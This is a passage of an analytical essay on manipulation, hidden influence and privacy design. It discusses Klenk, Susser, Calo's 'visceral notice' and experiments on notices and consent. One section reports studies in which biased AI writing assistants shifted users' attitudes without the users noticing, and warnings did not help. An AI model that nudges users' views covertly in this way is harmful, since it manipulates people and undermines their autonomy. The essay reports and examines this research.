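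This definition probably reverses both verdicts about the martinis. The friends who parade the drinks do not care whether they are giving anyone a reason to drink, while the friends who post the articles presumably chose them for the reasons they contain. The definition also fits the program that keeps whichever page sells most, since nobody has to show that the company wanted to hide anything. Its main disadvantage is that it is broad. Klenk accepts that it counts much ordinary selling as manipulation, along with some of what parents do with small children, and adds that manipulation is often permissible. Calling a company manipulative in this sense is therefore not enough to criticize it.

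If Klenk is right, unnoticed technology has no special connection with manipulation, and a loud notification may be as manipulative as a silent change to a page.

### Does knowing about an influence weaken it?

Klenk imagines Zaire, a marketing expert who is about to turn 30 and starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Susser and colleagues hold that once people know someone is trying to influence them, they take that into account like any other fact. The example suggests that people may take an attempt to influence them into account and still be unable to prevent its effect.

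Zaire is invented, but experiments on AI writing assistants give some evidence about real people. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people writing without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

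Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this with two more experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The 2,582 participants wrote about public issues while an assistant suggested biased completions for their text. The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterward, participants' attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position. The shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports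 that the suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did.

Scientific American reports that most participants did not think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own views had changed. The researchers warned some people beforehand that the assistant would be biased and told others afterwards that it had been, but Naaman said nothing helped.

The suggestions appeared in plain view, in the text participants were writing, but participants did not notice the bias or its effect on their opinions. These experiments therefore support the distinction between overlooking a device and overlooking an influence. They also give reason to doubt that people can discount an influence once they have been told about it.

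These results do not settle whether manipulation must be hidden. A general warning that an assistant is biased does not tell people which of their thoughts the assistant has affected. If the warned participants were as unaware as the others that they had changed their minds, then the influence was still hidden from them under the co-authors' definition, and Klenk cannot use the result as a case of open manipulation. A better test would need people who, like Zaire, can feel their opinion changing and know why. The result also may not extend to other kinds of influence, such as a default setting or the layout of a cafeteria, where a notice could tell people exactly what to look for.

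Research on advertising suggests that awareness sometimes does make a difference. In *Measuring Automated Influence*, Susser and Grimaldi (2021) reviewed studies of targeted advertisements and found mixed results. In one prominent study, advertisements matched to people's psychological traits were nearly 50% more effective than generic ones, though fewer than 1% of viewers bought anything. In other studies, targeting backfired because people found it too intrusive. Someone who finds an advertisement intrusive knows what to resist, whereas most participants in the writing experiments did not realise that their opinions had changed.

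## Making technology noticeable again: Susser's remedy and how it fares

If digital media hide effects that matter, designers could make those effects visible. The best argument against this comes from Donald Norman, whose book *The Invisible Computer* Susser quotes at some length. People pick up a tool to write a letter or reach a friend, and paying attention to the tool distracts them from that purpose. "Tools should be noticed only when they break," Norman wrote, and he called technology that gets in the way "a pest". A computer that reported everything it did with each keystroke would be useless for writing.

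Susser accepts all of this and asks only that designers interrupt people at chosen moments, which he calls *strategic opacity*. He and Norman still differ on how to judge a design. Norman asks whether people can get on with their intended task, while Susser worries about effects they aren't thinking about. By Norman's standard, someone who sends a password over an insecure connection without noticing has still had a good experience.

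### Alerts and the philosophy jobs wiki

Susser first gives the familiar examples of a web browser that prompts the user to confirm before sending sensitive information to a server that does not encrypt it, and a word processor that does the same before closing an unsaved document. With both alerts, the user learns of an internal effect in time to prevent it.

The third example is a website where philosophers looking for academic posts record which jobs departments have filled. At the height of the hiring season, some candidates refreshed the page over and over, so the owners added a message for anyone who loaded it often enough within a given period. In it, they remarked on how often the person had been visiting and suggested blocking the site for a while and doing something more productive, such as learning about a new philosophical topic. Susser says the owners used the technique "to considerable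 effect" but gives no figures on whether people visited less.

To show this message, the site has to count each person's visits and change the page accordingly, which makes it a simple case of what Susser later called an adaptive choice architecture. It seems harmless because it shows visitors what it has counted and because the owners gain nothing by sending people away. But a company could use the same technique to make customers reconsider cancelling a subscription, so interruptions protect people only if their designers want them to.

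Alerts also fit poorly with Susser's account of habit, because they make people stop and think before acting instead of letting them feel the effects afterwards. An alert may prevent one mistake without making the next less likely. People who rely on alerts may never form the habit, and would be no safer on a computer without them.

### How notices wear out

Susser himself points out a more serious weakness of alerts. Websites have long asked visitors to click "I agree" before going further, to make them consciously consider the legal terms. Visitors got used to the boxes, and most now click without reading. "The agreements have become transparent," Susser writes. His theory predicts this, and it also seems to predict that strategic opacity will stop working if designers use it often.

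Susser's answer comes from the legal scholar Ryan Calo. In *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, Calo (2012) accepts that written privacy notices mostly fail. According to a footnote in his 2011 draft, he and Victoria Groom tried to compare a short privacy policy with a long one. They put a link to the policy in the usual corner of a mock search engine, but had to give up the comparison because nobody in either group clicked on it. Calo also describes how people tune out warnings they see too often, so each new warning has to be louder than the last.

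Calo proposes *visceral notice*, which informs people through what they experience instead of through text. A stubbed toe hurts, and the pain conveys where the injury is and how bad it is faster than any message could. Road builders can cut rumble strips into a road instead of adding another sign. Calo describes three ways of doing something similar with technology:

- Designers can bring back a familiar signal. Digital cameras are silent, so lawmakers in Japan and the United States proposed making camera phones produce the click of a shutter.
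- They can use common psychological reactions. Each advertising network that follows a user around the web might have a cartoon figure that runs onto the bottom of the screen.
- They can show people what is happening to them in particular. Before the makers of the Firefox browser collected data from volunteers who were testing new features, they showed each volunteer the data and asked for permission to send it.

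The Firefox report fits Susser's argument best, because it reveals an internal effect the user would otherwise miss. For external effects, Susser borrows Calo's suggestion that websites use graphics to show comments on a post as directed at the person who wrote it. Calo expects this to help only with minor rudeness, since people who post racist or sexist rants presumably know they cause harm. That caution fits the survey evidence that people who are hostile online tend to be hostile offline too.

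### Must a signal stay noticeable?

Calo claims that repeated experiences do not necessarily lose their effect the way repeated messages do. The evidence, given in a footnote to the draft, is thin. In one study, people who took coffee on the honour system paid more often when a picture of a pair of eyes was nearby, and the effect was as large in week nine as in week two. Other research found that people who know computers well still respond to them socially. Calo says that more study is needed, and nine weeks is short compared with the years people spend using a phone.

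But a signal may not need to stay noticeable. Experienced drivers who hit a rumble strip steer back into the lane without thinking much about it, and a blind person feels the kerb without attending to the cane. Both signals still work after people get used to them because they change with the situation. The artificial engine noise that regulators considered for electric cars would likewise vary with the car's distance, so pedestrians could grow used to it and still hear a car approaching. An "I agree" box, however, looks the same whether the terms are harmless or outrageous, so people miss almost no information when they stop paying attention to it.

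If this is right, "opacity" is a slightly misleading name for what Susser needs, since by his own rule good feedback lets a tool recede. If users could sense data leaving their computer as a driver senses the edge of the road, they would learn more about what their actions do, and the computer might be no more intrusive than before. Norman might well approve, since in later work that Calo cites, he discusses bringing "natural signals" back into new settings. Interruptions would still be useful for rare and serious events, which happen too seldom for people to get used to them. But data leaving a computer has no natural feel, so designers would have to invent one and people would have to learn it.

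### Experiments on visceral notice and friction

Invented signals can mislead. In *Nudging online privacy behaviour with anthropomorphic cues*, Rodríguez-Priego, van Bavel and Monteleone (2021) tested whether a human-like figure on the screen makes people more careful with personal information. They asked 1,217 people in Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom to try a mock search engine. After four compulsory questions, participants chose one question to answer from each of three sets. Answering one of the questions in each set would reveal personal information, such as the address of a favourite restaurant in the town where the participant was born. Some participants saw an ordinary search page. Others saw a picture of a woman who looked like a customer service agent, and in some cases her eyes followed the cursor.

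The researchers expected people who felt watched to reveal less. But 59% of those who saw the still picture and 57% of those who saw the moving one chose at least one revealing question, compared with 50% of those who saw the ordinary page. Only the difference between the still picture and the ordinary page was statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers counted how many revealing questions each person chose. The researchers suspect the woman made people trust the site. Calo had already mentioned a study in which people rated a website as more trustworthy when an animated character seemed to be monitoring them.

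This is a poor result for the cartoon figures, but it counts less against Susser, because the experiment tested a general feeling of being watched, while he wants people to see particular effects of what they do. The woman did not show participants that they were revealing any information, and the text beneath her was a question about what they would like to search for. The pages with her picture also had a link to a privacy policy, which may have reassured people further, since many assume that any site with one protects their data.

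More informative notices have done better. *Bolder is Better* describes an experiment in which 2,274 people tried a fictitious fitness app and then had to recall the content of its short privacy notices. They were more aware of the app's data practices when it displayed the notices prominently, especially if the practices were risky. But the app was new to them, and they might pay less attention to the notices as they got used to them, as presumably happened with the "I agree" box.

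Some researchers now slow people down on purpose. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents of young children to review a learning website's privacy policy and decide whether to accept it for their child. The parents saw the policy in one of six formats, then took a six-question quiz and needed five correct answers to pass. The most successful format, plain text followed by slides that each stayed on screen for at least five seconds, had a first-attempt pass rate of 41.7%. The next best, a highlighted policy split into six timed pages, had a pass rate of 30.6%. In three of the formats, parents who failed had to review the policy and try again, and 64.9% of those who took the second quiz improved their score.

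More than half of the parents therefore failed at first even with the best format. The slides also repeated the main points as questions and answers, so the experiment does not show how much the delay itself helped.

In the other three formats, parents could accept the policy whatever their score, and 97.3% of those who failed accepted it. Ma and colleagues conclude that ordinary consent screens can record agreement from people who have not shown that they understand the terms. That is fair, but these parents had seen the correct answers before deciding, so some may have understood the policy by then and not minded it. They also knew they were only playing the part of a parent choosing a website. Still, the result suggests that making people notice something, and even correcting their mistakes about it, may not change what they do.

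None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether they formed better habits, which is the aim of Susser's remedy.

### What companies would have to do

In his 2017 essay, Susser leaves the remedy largely to designers and does not ask why their employers would want it. By the time he wrote *Invisible Influence*, he thought that companies that profit from influencing people have little reason to reveal how they do it. He quotes the story in Plato's *Republic* of a man who has the power to make himself invisible, and whom everyone would privately think a fool if he never took advantage of the power. *Invisible Influence* makes three proposals.

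Susser's first proposal amounts to strategic opacity. He argues that designers should sometimes make an experience "seamful" instead of seamless, so that people can see how a system is influencing them. He takes the term "seamful" from Matthew Chalmers and Areti Galani. Michael Wheeler argues separately that smart tools should sometimes become noticeable to their users again. But a pause before an advertisement would leave the influence hidden unless the app also explained why it had chosen that advertisement for that person.

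The second proposal is that companies disclose to people that they use adaptive choice architectures, what they want to achieve with them and how the systems work. Warnings failed in the writing-assistant experiments, which gives some reason to doubt that disclosure would protect users. Regulators and researchers could still use the information.

The third is a strict duty of care. People who make decisions for others, such as parents and guardians, must act in the interests of those in their charge. Susser follows the philosopher Robert Goodin in thinking that anyone whose choices can harm another person's interests has a special responsibility to protect them. He concludes that companies should have to build systems that "beyond any doubt advance users' interests".

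This proposal goes furthest toward solving the problem, because it would protect people who notice nothing. But the standard is probably too demanding, since few products benefit every user beyond any doubt. It also does not quite match Susser's complaint that manipulation undermines autonomy. A fitness app that secretly exploited its users' fears to make them exercise might satisfy a duty to advance their interests. Susser acknowledges that questions about autonomy would remain even if companies met the standard.

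### Notices that nobody has to read

In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, Susser (2019) relies even less on users. American privacy law mostly lets companies do what they like with people's data as long as they announce it and people agree. Susser agrees with critics that this approach has failed. Refusing may mean giving up pictures of one's grandchildren, and the average person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies they come across online, according to a 2008 estimate. Timed slides and quizzes would take even longer. He therefore wants rules that forbid harmful uses of data outright, much as food safety rules let people eat without inspecting the kitchen.

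Susser still wants to keep the notices. Once they no longer have to support a legal agreement, they can be short, and he again recommends Calo's visceral notice. For instance, a notice might warn people that a cloud storage service sends their documents to another company, so that those with sensitive files could store them elsewhere. Notices can also work without users reading them. When a 1999 law required American financial institutions to describe their privacy practices, many had to find out for the first time how data moved through their organisations, and some then changed their practices. Customers ignored the notices, but the effect did not depend on their attention and so cannot fade as they get used to seeing them.

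Susser recognises that people may take the mere presence of a notice as a sign that they are safe, and that companies may use notices to shift responsibility onto users. He therefore wants the rules as well.

In a later chapter, *From Procedural Rights to Political Economy*, Susser focuses mainly on changing the industry. He thinks expecting individuals to manage their own data is as unrealistic as expecting them to manage air quality. He argues that protecting privacy requires ending the business of collecting personal information for profit. The measures he discusses include legal duties of loyalty, confidentiality and care, and a ban on advertising based on personal profiles, which would still let companies match advertisements to the page on which they appear. Individuals would still need some help, and Susser cites the 2017 essay to support his remark that "transparency still brings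 some benefits", though by "transparency" he means disclosure here.

These measures would make some blind habits less harmful. If companies could not build profiles, it would matter less that people cannot feel their data leaving the phone. A keystroke logger would be as dangerous as before, since its author is already breaking the law. The measures also would not help someone who sends a hurtful text message and never sees the recipient's face. Susser's later work on privacy offers no replacement for the essay's proposals for habits of that kind.
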